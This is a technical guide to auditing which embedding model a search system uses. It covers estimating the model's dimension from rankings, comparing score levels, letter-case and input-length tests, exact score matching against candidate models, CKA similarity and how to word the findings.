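A faster method gives an approximate answer. The team collected rankings of a language model's entire vocabulary, from the most to the least likely next token. They replaced each token's score with its position in the ranking, subtracted the average position and computed the singular values of the resulting matrix. The values dropped sharply after the *d*-th, as they do with the actual scores. The main test used Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens.

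Positions work because their correlations are close to those of the scores. If two tokens' scores follow a joint Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in two variables), the correlation ρ between the scores follows from the correlation ρ_S between the positions:

$$\rho=2\sin\left(\frac{\pi\rho_S}{6}\right)$$

For example, a correlation of 0.30 between positions corresponds to 0.313 between scores. The relationship is nearly linear for weak correlations, so the table of positions has nearly the same strong directions as the table of scores.

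The proof assumes that the model's internal vectors are Gaussian, that every token's score varies by the same amount across prompts, and that different tokens' scores are only weakly correlated. On real text, most tokens' scores varied by similar amounts. The internal vectors were clearly not Gaussian, but the method still recovered the output matrix fairly well.

A search system that ranks documents by dot product has the same limit on rank, so the method should also work there if the auditor can get complete rankings. The auditor would not need to know how the system converts its scores if the conversion preserves their order, as (1 + cosine)/2 and min-max rescaling of each response do. However, documents on related topics have strongly correlated scores, so the auditor would need a varied collection. The study tested only language models, but it suggests that other models with a similar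 limit on rank may also have recognizable rankings.

Positions are also less precise than scores. If a query's scores follow a bell curve, a linear function of the scores leaves about 4.5% of the variance in the positions unexplained. For a 768-dimensional model with evenly spread vectors, this is equivalent to an error of about 0.008 in each cosine, nearly three times the error from rounding to two decimals. With 2,000 queries and 2,000 documents, an error this large could hide the weakest directions. Language models have an advantage here because each ranking covers tens of thousands of tokens.

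Short lists are a bigger obstacle. When only the top *k* tokens were available, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues treated the rest as tied. Their estimate of Pythia-70M's output matrix became more accurate than a closely related model's matrix only when *k* reached about 16,000. Counting dimensions is easier than recovering the matrix, but search services often return 50 results or fewer.

Some systems reveal only which of two texts is closer to a third. cblearn, a Python library, can estimate a dimension from such comparisons by fitting models with increasing numbers of dimensions until accuracy on held-out comparisons stops improving significantly. It tests one, two and three dimensions by default, and according to its documentation, a wider range can make the test less sensitive. The method comes from research on human perception, which involves few dimensions.

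### Unordered results

An unordered list shows only which *k* documents scored highest. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *R^{2k} is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, prove that a model with 2*k* dimensions can produce every possible list of *k* documents, however large the collection. This holds for dot product and Euclidean distance, and cosine needs at most one more dimension.

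The proof places the documents along a curve. For lists of two, give each document a different number *t* and the vector (*t*, *t*², *t*³, *t*⁴). To retrieve the documents with *t* = 1 and *t* = 3, start from a polynomial that is 0 at those two values and negative everywhere else:

$$-(t-1)^2(t-3)^2=-9+24t-22t^2+8t^3-t^4$$

The last four coefficients form the query vector (24, −22, 8, −1). Its dot product with each document is the value of the polynomial plus 9:

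| *t* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 |

The two chosen documents score 9 and all the others score less, as would any documents added to the curve. The same method works for every other pair. For lists of *k* documents, the polynomial has degree 2*k*, so the vectors need 2*k* coordinates.

Unordered lists of ten therefore can't rule out a model with 21 dimensions, and lists of 50 can't rule out one with 101. Knowing the order or even the exact dot products adds very little. The earlier argument that *k* coordinates can reproduce *k* scores per query ignored the requirement that documents missing from a list score lower. If each document's vector also has a constant coordinate of 1, a polynomial of degree 2*k* can match any *k* scores and meet this requirement. Lists of 50 dot products therefore always fit some model with 101 dimensions.

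The theorem also gives a lower limit, since a model that can produce every possible list of *k* documents needs at least *k* − 1 dimensions. An auditor can't use this in practice, because 1,000 documents have about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten to check.

These small models exist in theory but may be impossible to build. Wang, Yin and colleagues point out that computers store coordinates with limited precision, and that a network would have to learn the right vector for an enormous number of queries. In 2025, Weller and colleagues optimized the vectors directly and found that larger collections needed more dimensions. Extrapolating their curve for lists of two gives a limit of about 219,000 documents for 384 dimensions, whereas the theorem requires only four or five dimensions for any number of documents.

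Wang, Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the optimization. They repeated the experiment with each query vector fixed at the average of its two documents' vectors. Having fewer numbers to adjust should have made the task harder, but the resulting models handled more documents than the curve allows. An auditor who fails to fit a small model to a set of result lists therefore can't conclude that the hidden model is larger.

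## Narrowing the model family from score levels and input handling

Even knowing the exact dimension usually leaves dozens of possible models. The auditor can shorten the list with a few hundred extra requests by measuring how high unrelated texts score and which differences between texts the system ignores.

### What a known dimension leaves open

*Text Model*, the online catalogue of the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a public comparison of embedding models, lists roughly 155 models in its section on instruction models. Of these, 32 have 768 dimensions, 35 have 1,024 and just over 30 have 4,096. An auditor who measures 768 can rule out about four fifths of the list, but the remaining 32 models come from more than a dozen developers. A rare dimension narrows the list much further. For example, only four models have 896 dimensions, and all are versions of KaLM-embedding.

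Many models share a dimension because developers usually take an existing language model and train it further, and the dimension is normally the width of that model's internal vectors. BERT, which Google released in 2018, has a width of 768 in its base size and 1,024 in its large size. In the catalogue, bge-base-en, e5-base and snowflake-arctic-embed-m, from three different developers, each have 109 million parameters and 768 dimensions. Their large versions each have 335 million parameters and 1,024 dimensions. Many of the 4,096-dimensional models build on Mistral or Llama language models with about seven billion parameters.

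Models with the same dimension can also behave alike even when they come from different families. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2024) compared the embeddings of 19 models and found that the large BGE model was much closer to UAE-Large-V1 and mxbai-embed-large-v1, two 1,024-dimensional models from other developers, than to the smaller BGE models. An auditor who narrows the list to models like BGE-large may therefore still have three possible developers.

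### Why unrelated texts score 0.7 with one model and 0 with another

In *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, GiliGold, who was using an E5 model, could not find a pair of texts with a low score. "How are you feeling?" and "I was born in 1933, germany" had a cosine of 0.76, and "armadillo" and "read" had 0.79. With other models, such pairs score close to 0. Parupudi measured an average cosine for random pairs of 0.016 with all-mpnet-base, 0.316 with BGE-base and 0.696 with E5-large.

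The immediate cause is the crowding of vectors described earlier. If all vectors have length 1, the average cosine over a large set of texts is the squared length of their average vector μ:

$$\text{mean}(\cos)=|\mu|^2$$

The mean vector μ is longer when a model's vectors crowd in one direction, because they cancel out less. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, estimated μ for 38 models from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. Its length was 0.19 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (an average cosine of 0.04) and 0.83 for e5-base-v2 (an average cosine of 0.69). They deliberately added crowded models to their list, so it does not show how common crowding is.

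The E5 developers blame a training setting called the temperature. According to intfloat's *Update README.md*, E5 scores lie between about 0.7 and 1.0 because the developers trained with a low temperature of 0.01. During this training, the model receives a text, one match and many non-matches. It has to minimize

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum e^{s^-/\tau}}$$

where *s*⁺ is the cosine with the match, *s*⁻ is the cosine with each non-match and τ is the temperature. Suppose the match has a cosine of 0.9 and 255 non-matches have 0.8. At a temperature of 0.1, the fraction is only about 1%, so training keeps pushing the texts apart. At 0.01, a gap of 0.1 is enough to make the fraction 99%, and there is little left to gain.

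The formula also depends only on the gaps between cosines. Cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 give the same loss as 0.1 and 0, so the formula doesn't force the cosines of unrelated texts down to 0. These cosines are often already high in the networks that developers start from. In Parupudi's measurements, random pairs averaged 0.55 with plain BERT and 0.95 with RoBERTa, a related network. A low temperature probably lets a model learn its task while these cosines stay high.

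Other evidence partly supports this account. The BGE developers also used a temperature of 0.01, and their model page, *bge base en*, gives a typical score range of 0.6 to 1. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) found that low temperatures left non-matching pairs far above 0 in models that embed more than one kind of data. But in *Effective Post-Training Embedding Compression via Temperature Control in Contrastive Training*, Dinu, Barrett and colleagues (2025) trained text models at temperatures from 0.04 to 0.4 and found no steady relationship between temperature and how evenly the vectors spread. They could not train strong models below 0.04, so their experiment provides little evidence about 0.01. An auditor should not try to infer the temperature from the scores.

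Not every family has a characteristic score level. The six E5 models in Ren and colleagues' list have similar average cosines, between 0.69 and 0.74. But bge-base-en averages 0.67, while its successor, bge-base-en-v1.5, averages 0.35. Scores also fell with OpenAI's newer models. In the forum thread *Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above .68*, a sentence about a recession and one about tulips scored 0.70 with text-embedding-ada-002, and a reply said that scores from the newer models go down to about 0.

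### Comparing histograms of scores

In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) ran six models on the same 1,379 sentence pairs from a public benchmark. Human raters gave 24.5% of the pairs a similarity rating of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 varied widely between models.

| Model | Share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 | Rank correlation with human ratings |
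|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 0.813 |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1% | 0.861 |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 0.819 |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 0.859 |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 0.864 |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 0.854 |

All six models rank the pairs about equally well, so score levels are almost useless for judging their quality. The levels clearly separate e5-base from all-mpnet, but not from gte-base, which comes from a different developer. The difference of 1.9 percentage points between e5-base and gte-base is equivalent to 26 pairs. If the auditor used a different sample of 1,379 pairs for each model, chance would typically shift the difference by about 1.4 points. Score levels therefore divide these six models into a low group and a high group, with bge-base in between.

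To use this on an unknown system, the auditor compares its whole distribution of scores with those of the candidates:

1. Choose about 200 unrelated pairs and 200 related ones, all short and in one language, and keep them fixed.
2. Collect their scores from the system and undo any known conversion.
3. Run every candidate on the same pairs, with the prefixes its developer recommends.
4. Draw one histogram for the unrelated pairs and another for the related pairs, for the system and for each candidate.
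5. For each candidate, find the score threshold at which the shares of pairs above it differ most between the candidate and the system.
6. Drop the candidates with large differences and keep all the others.

With a threshold of 0.8, for example, step 5 gives a difference of 65 percentage points between all-mpnet and e5-base in Tacheny's data. Unrelated pairs are more useful than near-paraphrases, which score high with every model. The six models' cosines differed by 0.33 on average for pairs that people considered unrelated and by 0.08 for near-paraphrases.

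When a candidate can be run, comparing its scores with the system's pair by pair is a stronger test than comparing histograms. Histograms are still useful when the candidate set includes a close relative of the model but not the model itself. A new E5 model with the usual training would probably have a histogram similar to those of other E5 models, even if its individual scores matched none of theirs.

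### Letter case

Before splitting text into tokens, the tokenizer of an "uncased" BERT model converts it to lowercase, so "Polish furniture" and "polish furniture" get the same vector. Other tokenizers preserve case. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) shows that Llama 3's tokenizer keeps "Running" whole but splits "RUNNING" into "RUN" and "NING". Gemma 2's tokenizer keeps both whole, as different tokens.

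To test whether the system discards letter case, the auditor sends ten queries in normal case and again in capitals, then compares their scores against the same 20 documents. If all 200 differences are within the noise floor, the system discards case. Scoring the two versions of a query directly against each other is less reliable, because prefixes can lower even a text's score with itself.

Small differences in score do not prove that the capitals reached the model. In *Issue*, a question to one model's developers, linhphanff reported a score of 0.9995 for two copies of "We recommend". The reply attributed this to 16-bit arithmetic. It added that anyone loading the model with a common software library has to switch the model to evaluation mode. Otherwise the library randomly turns off parts of the network, and the same sentence gets two different vectors. An auditor who forgets this step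 could wrongly reject the right candidate.

A clear score difference between the two spellings rules out uncased models, provided that no keyword search, reranker or query rewriting affects the score. Identical scores are weaker evidence, because the operator may lowercase all text before it reaches a cased model. *To Case or Not to Case* (2026) tested search models with and without this lowercasing.

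### Length limits

Every embedding model has a maximum input length, and the software around it often cuts off longer text without warning. Of the 19 models that Caspari and colleagues compared, 16 accept 512 tokens, OpenAI's two models accept 8,191, and SFR-Embedding-Mistral accepts 32,768. Some newer, smaller models also have long limits. OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, lists 32,768 tokens for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Embed 1B, from July 2026.

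The auditor can look for an input limit by sending two long queries that share their first 600 tokens and then continue for several hundred tokens on different subjects, such as football and chemistry. If both get the same scores against a varied set of documents, the system probably ignores everything after token 600. A binary search on the point where the texts diverge can locate a limit of up to 8,191 tokens to within about eight tokens in ten rounds. The endings have to differ a lot because some models give the end of a text less weight than the beginning, so a small change there could be indistinguishable from noise. As a control, the auditor should check that the same change near the start of the text alters the scores.

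The exact cut-off point also helps identify the tokenizer. For example, "UNBELIEVABLY" is five tokens for Gemma 2, six for Llama 3 and seven for Mistral. If a text repeated this word, a limit of 8,192 tokens would cut it after about 1,640 copies with Gemma 2's tokenizer, 1,370 with Llama 3's and 1,170 with Mistral's. The auditor should run the actual test text through each candidate's tokenizer and compare the predicted cut-off points with the observed one, allowing a few tokens for prefixes and special markers.

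Chunking can look like a length limit. Caspari and colleagues, for example, split their documents into chunks of 256 tokens. If a query matches a document's first chunk best, editing the text at token 600 doesn't change the document's score, even though the system has stored the later text in another chunk. Sending an excerpt from the later text as a query, as in the earlier test for chunking, shows which of the two is happening. Sending the whole text as a query usually avoids chunking, unless the system rewrites and shortens queries.

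The platform hosting a model may also set its own input limit. Lucidworks' *Pre-trained embedding models* says that its service cuts text to the first 512 tokens for the models it hosts, unless a model's page says otherwise. A cut-off at 512 tokens therefore doesn't rule out a model with a longer limit.

If text at token 3,000 clearly affects the score, a model with a 512-token limit can't have read the whole text in one pass. But the system could have split the text, embedded each part and averaged the vectors. Tacheny embedded multi-sentence texts this way, one sentence at a time. The auditor can check for this by reordering the sentences, which doesn't change an average of separate sentence vectors but usually slightly changes the vector from a model that reads the whole text.

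### Combining the clues

Of the 32 catalogue models with 768 dimensions, 16 have an input limit of about 512 tokens, seven accept about 2,000 and nine about 8,200. Measuring the limit reliably therefore rules out at least half of them. The score level then separates some of the remaining models. The table lists six models with 768 dimensions and the average cosines implied by Ren and colleagues' measurements.

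| Model | Token limit | Average cosine of unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| e5-base-v2 | 512 | 0.69 |
| bge-base-en | 512 | 0.67 |
| snowflake-arctic-embed-m | 512 | 0.58 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 512 | 0.35 |
| gte-multilingual-base | about 8,200 | 0.40 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | about 8,200 | 0.35 |

A system with a score level of 0.35 could use bge-base-en-v1.5 or nomic-embed-text-v1, and the length test can distinguish them. If the level is 0.68 and the input limit is 512 tokens, e5-base-v2 and bge-base-en both remain possible, and the auditor needs individual scores to choose between them.

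Vector length is another possible clue. Ren and colleagues checked 29 models, and all but one produced unit-length vectors. The exception was paraphrase-multilingual-MiniLM-L12-v2, whose vectors had an average length of about 4.3. If a system reports dot products from this model, a text's score with itself is around 18 instead of 1.

Catalogue errors could eliminate the right model, so the auditor should check the details of every remaining candidate in its developer's documentation. For example, the MTEB catalogue gives 512 dimensions for bge-small-en-v1.5, where Caspari and colleagues list 384. It also gives mxbai-embed-xsmall-v1 a limit of 512 tokens, but its developer, Mixedbread, states 4,096 in *Our Embedding Models*.

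### False leads from rescaling, fine-tuning and different texts

A conversion can make one model's score level look like another's. Random pairs average about 0.41 with E5-Mistral. If a system reports (1 + cosine)/2, the average becomes 0.70, about the same as the unconverted average for E5-large. The rank test cannot reveal this straight-line conversion. The developer who answered GiliGold even suggested a formula that stretches E5's scores to run from about −1 to 1:

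$$\text{new score}=\frac{2\,(\text{old score}-0.85)}{1.0-0.7}$$

This formula changes the score of 0.76 for the two unrelated sentences to about −0.6, which no longer looks like an E5 score.

If identical texts still score 1 after a straight-line conversion, the auditor can use a ratio that the conversion leaves unchanged:

$$\frac{1-\text{mean score of related pairs}}{1-\text{mean score of unrelated pairs}}$$

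Suppose related pairs average 0.90 and unrelated pairs 0.70. These averages are 0.10 and 0.30 below 1, a ratio of one third. With (1 + cosine)/2 the averages become 0.95 and 0.85, and with the stretching formula they become 0.33 and −1, but the ratio is still one third. The auditor can calculate this ratio for each candidate and compare the results.

The ratio fails if the conversion is nonlinear. Tacheny proposes one that turns each model's cosines into estimates of human ratings. It reduced the average difference between two models' scores for the same pair from 0.18 to less than 0.08. If an operator adopted it, much of the evidence from score levels would disappear. The order of the pairs would survive almost completely, and it contains some information about the model. Two models disagreed about which of two pairs scored higher in 8% to 15% of all such comparisons, depending on the models.

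Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, can also change the score level. The average cosine implied by Ren and colleagues' figures is 0.04 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 but 0.67 for GIST-all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a version with additional training. In *Finetuning BGE large increases score for false query*, a user found that dissimilar sentences scored higher after they trained a BGE model on their own data. Fine-tuning usually leaves the dimension, tokenizer and length limit unchanged. If these match a candidate but the score level does not, the system may run a fine-tuned copy, so the auditor should keep the candidate on the list.

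Changing the texts can shift the score level as much as changing the model. Four sentence-embedding models in Parupudi's study averaged between 0.02 and 0.05 on random pairs, while a model of the same type averaged at least 0.3 in the invoice study mentioned earlier. Even with one model, GiliGold's examples show scores of about 0.75 for pairs of unrelated sentences and between 0.79 and 0.85 for pairs of single words. Published averages are therefore only a rough guide, and the auditor should run the system and the candidates on the same texts.

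Language made little difference in the one case that Ren and colleagues tested. For multilingual-e5-large-instruct, the implied average cosine was 0.72 on English Wikipedia and 0.71 on a mix of ten languages. The model is multilingual, so the result may not apply to one trained only on English. The wording of the prompt mattered more. An instruction to classify the text raised the average from 0.72 to 0.86, while a search instruction raised it to 0.74. An auditor who doesn't know the operator's prompt should try several prompts with each candidate model before ruling it out.

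## Naming the exact model by comparison with candidates

To name the model, the auditor runs every remaining candidate on the same text pairs and checks whether one reproduces the system's scores. This is the strongest use of similarity scores, because two different models rarely give a pair the same cosine to four decimals.

In an extreme example from a Hugging Face model card, the Chinese words for "China" and "People's Republic of China" have a cosine of 0.9993 with bge-m3 and 0.7288 with mxbai-embed-large-v1. On ordinary sentence pairs, the cosines of Tacheny's six models differed by 0.18 on average, which is thousands of times the rounding error at four decimals.

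A few pairs are enough to reject an unrelated model. If a wrong candidate's error is equally likely to lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, its score will fall within 0.0005 of the system's for about one pair in 200. The chance of this happening for all of ten independent pairs is about 1 in 10²³. The auditor still needs a few hundred pairs to distinguish closely related models and to check that a match holds for different kinds of text.

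### Preparing the candidates

Raelijohn and colleagues point out that several vendors of search systems publish lists of the embedding models they offer, so the vendor's list is a good place to start. Commercial models can also be candidates, because the auditor can send the texts to the developer's service, get the vectors back and compute the cosines.

The model's name alone does not fix its scores, so each candidate has several variants:

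- Versions. According to *bge base en*, the BGE developers released version 1.5 partly to improve the distribution of similarity scores. The old and new versions need separate tests.
- Prefixes. The operator may use the recommended ones, leave them out or put the same one on both sides.
- Shortened vectors. If the measured dimension is 768, the candidates include longer models that still work when cut to 768 coordinates. The auditor can cut the full vectors and rescale them without running the model again.
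- Numerical precision. The files on WhereIsAI's *UAE-Large-V1* page include 16-bit and 8-bit copies of the model.

With three choices of prefix and three of precision, the 32 catalogue models that have 768 dimensions already make 288 variants.

The choice of texts matters most for closely related models, which may agree on nearly every text. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) studied a similar problem with language models in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*. They fine-tuned 100 copies of one model, half of them on data that included political questions, and tried to use the answers to tell the two groups apart. Political queries separated the groups much better than queries on unrelated topics. In the simplest case of their analysis, the chance that *m* random queries are all uninformative is ρ^*m*, where ρ is the share of uninformative queries. If 90% of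 texts can't separate two related models, there is about a 1% chance that none of 44 random texts can.

An auditor can improve on choosing pairs at random by scoring a few thousand pairs with all the candidates and keeping the pairs on which the closest candidates differ most. This requires no requests to the system under test.

### Setting the threshold before seeing the scores

One candidate always matches best, even if the true model is not on the list. The auditor therefore needs an open-set decision, which allows the answer "none of the candidates", and has to set its threshold in advance. Choosing the threshold after seeing the results makes it easy to accept whichever candidate ranked first.

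1. Run each candidate on two kinds of hardware and at different precisions, and record how much its own scores change.
2. Measure the difference between the scores of every two candidates on the same pairs.
3. Set the threshold above the changes within a model and below the differences between models. Treat candidates that are too close to separate as a group.
4. Remove one model from the list, use its scores as if they came from an unknown system, and check that the procedure returns "none". Repeat this for every model.
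5. Write down the threshold, collect the system's scores and undo any conversion.
6. Compute the median absolute difference for each variant on half of the pairs. Confirm the best one on the other half.

The last step is necessary because the best of 288 results can look good by luck. The median limits the influence of a single noisy text, but the auditor should also report how many pairs miss by a wide margin. Several large misses on long texts may point to chunking.

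A threshold of 0.001 would often be reasonable for scores with four decimals. The changes estimated earlier for BGE in 16-bit formats, about 0.0002 at most, are well below it.

Dynamic 8-bit arithmetic is a more serious problem. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the median cosine of 0.956 between 8-bit and 32-bit vectors, mentioned earlier, corresponds to a distance of about 0.30. Dividing by √384 gives a score error of 0.015 if one vector has shifted and about 0.02 if both have. The right model would fail the test unless the auditor also ran an 8-bit copy. Even that copy might not match exactly if its batches differ from the system's.

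If the system applies an unknown linear conversion to its scores, the auditor can fit a slope and a constant for each candidate before measuring the differences. With 300 pairs, fitting these two numbers only slightly improves a wrong candidate's match.

### Using only the order of the scores

Sometimes the conversion from cosine to score is unknown and nonlinear, but higher cosines still produce higher scores. The auditor can then compare how the system and the candidate rank pairs by similarity. If the system scores A and B as more similar than C and D, but the candidate gives C and D the higher similarity, the candidate has reversed that comparison.

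Any two of Tacheny's six models reversed at least 8% of such comparisons. A wrong candidate with that rate agrees with the system on a single comparison 92% of the time. The chance that it agrees on 100 independent comparisons is

$$0.92^{100}\approx 0.00024$$

or about 0.02%.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the comparisons are independent, so each comparison should use two pairs of texts that appear in no other comparison. 100 comparisons therefore need 200 pairs. Comparing 15 pairs with each other would produce 105 comparisons, but many of the results would follow from others. For example, if the first pair scores above the second and the second above the third, the first must also score above the third. Even separate pairs can share a topic that two models handle similarly, which would make a false match more likely than the calculated probability.

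Testing many candidates also raises the risk of a false match. With 288 variants, the chance that at least one wrong variant agrees on all 100 comparisons could be up to 7%. The right candidate may also fail, because noise can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores. Using 200 comparisons and allowing up to two reversals addresses both problems. A wrong candidate with an 8% reversal rate would then pass about once in 100,000 attempts.

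Distinguishing a model from a close relative takes far more comparisons. A fine-tuned copy that reverses only 1% of comparisons would have a 37% chance of agreeing with the original on all 100, and the auditor would need about 830 comparisons to reduce that chance to 0.02%. The 8% figure comes from comparisons between unrelated pairs of sentences. An ordinary result list compares documents only for the same query, where the rate may be different.

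### Measuring how close the nearest candidate is

When nothing matches exactly, the auditor can still look for related models. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) summarizes the similarity of two models as a number from 0 to 1. It needs one score matrix from each model, with the same texts as rows and columns, so the models can have different dimensions. In the version that Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, use, the formula is

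$$\text{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar L_{ij}^2}}$$

where *K* and *L* are the two matrices, and the bars mean that the row averages and then the column averages have been subtracted. This is the cosine formula with two whole tables in place of two vectors. A straight-line conversion with a positive slope doesn't affect the result, because the subtraction removes the constant and the division removes the slope.

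CKA stays high even when the scores change a lot, as long as the texts keep roughly the same arrangement. In the earlier example, the first model places three texts at 0°, 60° and 120°. A second model that places them at 0°, 90° and 180° lowers all three cosines between different texts by 0.5, but its CKA with the first model is still 0.98. If the second model instead swaps the last two texts, placing the three at 0°, 120° and 60°, the CKA is only 0.41.

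CKA can also be high for unrelated models if there are too few texts. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that its baseline grows roughly in proportion to the dimension divided by the number of texts. If both models spread their vectors evenly over *d* directions, the baseline for *n* texts works out at about *d*/(*n* + *d*). For 768 dimensions this gives:

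| Texts | CKA of two unrelated models |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.79 |
| 2,000 | 0.28 |
| 20,000 | 0.04 |

Real models have a lower effective dimension, so their baselines are lower. To measure the baseline, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the texts in one of the two matrices and compute the score again. If none of 999 shuffles reaches the original value, the *p*-value is 1/1,000. An auditor who reports the best of 30 candidates has to score all 30 on each shuffle and keep the highest score, because the best of many scores is higher even by chance.

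Passing this test is still weak evidence that two models are the same. Shuffling tests whether they have anything in common, and nearly all text models do, since they place related texts near each other. A better baseline is the CKA between known models from different families, computed on the same texts.

### What CKA showed about model families

Caspari and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 on five public search collections, using their 19 models, which are now old. Most models were closest to members of their own family, including OpenAI's two text-embedding-3 models and both T5 families. But family resemblance can mislead, because the BGE and GTE families overlapped. Gte-small was closest to bge-small, and gte-base was closest to bge-base.

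The cross-family group mentioned earlier, bge-large, UAE and mxbai, had the highest CKA scores of all and looked almost identical. Training may partly explain this, since Mixedbread's *mxbai embed large v1* page describes fine-tuning with the AnglE loss, which came from UAE's developers. That does not explain why BGE is so close to both, and a high CKA score does not prove that one developer copied another.

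The team also measured the overlap between two models' top ten results with the Jaccard score, which is the number of shared results divided by the number of distinct results across both lists. Most pairs scored below 0.5, meaning they shared fewer than seven of their ten results, and even the most similar models scored only somewhat above 0.6. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and SFR-Embedding-Mistral had a high CKA, but their Jaccard score on the largest collection, with 171,000 documents, was 0.18, or about three shared results out of ten.

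Shi and colleagues suggest that overlap falls in larger collections because the ten nearest documents lie closer to the query, so the comparison depends on finer differences between the models. An auditor who wants to distinguish two similar models should therefore prefer a large collection.

Exact scores can also separate models that CKA barely distinguishes. After the best rescaling, the part of one centred matrix that the other can't reproduce has a relative size of

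$$\sqrt{1-\text{CKA}^2}$$

For a CKA of 0.98, this is 20%. If a typical centred score is 0.1, the models' scores differ by about 0.02, roughly 600 times the noise floor at four decimals. Even with a CKA of 0.9999, the difference would be about 0.0014, more than 40 times the noise floor. Caspari and colleagues did not test exact matching, but bge-large, UAE and mxbai should be distinguishable unless their scores are far closer than expected from the CKA results.

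### Whether models are becoming too similar to identify

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that capable models converge on a shared representation of the world. If they converged completely, similarity scores would no longer identify the model that produced them.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for text models. Its method, vec2vec, learns to translate vectors from one model's space into another's without any matching examples. Across 20 combinations of five models, the translated vectors had average cosines of 0.74 to 0.92 with the true vectors. In most combinations, the translation was closer to the correct vector than to any of about 8,000 others at least 95% of the time.

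That is impressive, but exact matching requires much more accuracy. Two unit-length vectors with a cosine of 0.92 are 0.40 apart. If this error has no preferred direction, it changes a score by about 0.40/√768, or 0.014. At a cosine of 0.74, the score changes by about 0.026. Scores computed from translated vectors would therefore differ from the true scores by hundreds of times the noise floor.

Later studies disagree about what converges. Gröger and colleagues compared vision and language models and corrected for chance similarity. Larger models still agreed more about which items are neighbours, but most of the trend in CKA disappeared, and distances between neighbours did not converge in the same way. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that models also increasingly agree on the links that connect the whole collection.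 They then gave each shared link a weight of

$$e^{-|\log(D_1/D_2)|/\tau}$$

where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are its lengths in the two models after rescaling, and τ sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 1%, the weight is 0.99 for τ = 1, 0.37 for τ = 0.01 and practically zero for τ = 0.0001. As the team made the test stricter, agreement fell and the advantage of larger models faded.

Shi and colleagues dispute parts of both studies. They show that when researchers report the best match over many layers, the correction for chance can itself remove the trend in CKA, so they consider it an open question whether the overall geometry converges. They also find that about 88% of the shared links in You and colleagues' measure just join an item to its nearest neighbour.

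This dispute matters little for exact matching. Two models can find the same neighbours for every input and still produce different scores, because any change that preserves the order of the distances also preserves the neighbours. These studies mostly compare images with captions, so they don't measure how fast text models are converging. A more immediate problem is that some developers train a small model to reproduce a larger one's table of cosines. If the training succeeds, the small model's scores could be much closer to the larger one's than those of an independently trained model.

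### When the vectors themselves are available

An auditor with access to the vectors can use other methods, such as the classifier in Jina AI's *Identifying Embedding Models from Raw Numerical Values*. This small neural network reads a vector as a string of digits and predicts which model produced it. The team trained it on vectors that more than 25 models produced for 10,000 texts. They counted different task instructions for the same model as separate classes, for a total of 68. The network was right 87% of the time, compared with 1.5% for random guessing. It separated model families easily, and most of its mistakes came from confusing different instructions for the same model.

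This classifier relies on patterns in the individual coordinates, so it can't work from scores alone, and a provider could evade it by rotating the vectors. It has no class for an unknown model, so it always picks one of the 68. It is most useful for a database of vectors whose original texts are missing. If the texts are available, the auditor can embed them with each candidate and compare the cosines.

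Ownership tests address the problem of rotation. In Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection*, the owner of a model suspects that a competitor has trained a copy on its vectors and disguised the results. The copy's vectors may have been rotated, multiplied by a constant and shifted. The test reverses these changes in four steps:

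1. Fit a sphere to the suspect's vectors and use its radius to restore their scale.
2. Subtract the average vector from each set.
3. Find the rotation that brings the two sets closest together.
4. Measure the remaining squared distance and compare it with the distances to several reference models.

For copies of OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 on a set of emails, the disguise raised the average squared distance from 0.04 to 25.36, and alignment reduced it to 0.03. The test detected the copies on all four text datasets with 2,000 samples, but on none with 1,000. The vectors have 1,536 coordinates, so 1,000 samples are probably too few to constrain the fitted rotation.

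Zhang and colleagues used only three reference models and did not test an innocent suspect model, so the rate of false accusations is unknown. The alignment also targets the owner's model and not the references, so the fitting alone might bring an unrelated model closer to the owner's.

An auditor who has scores can compare the tables directly, without most of this alignment, because rotation does not change the scores. The centring step in CKA also removes the effect of a shift if the table of dot products or squared distances is complete.

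### Wording the finding

An audit report should name the model only as precisely as the evidence allows.

| Result | Suitable wording | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate passes the threshold | "The scores match this model and version, and none of the other candidates tested" | A renamed or rotated copy, or an untested near-copy |
| Several candidates pass | "The scores match this group of models" | Any member of the group |
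| One candidate is much closer than the rest but fails | "The scores resemble this model but do not match the variants tested" | A fine-tuned or imitated copy, or a different prefix or precision |
| No candidate is close | "None of the models and settings tested reproduces the scores" | An unlisted model, an unlisted conversion or another stage in the system |

A match is strong evidence of which model produced the tested scores. It does not show that the system uses the same model for every customer or will still use it next month. The report should state the date, the texts, the number of candidates, the threshold and the median difference, so that others can repeat the test.

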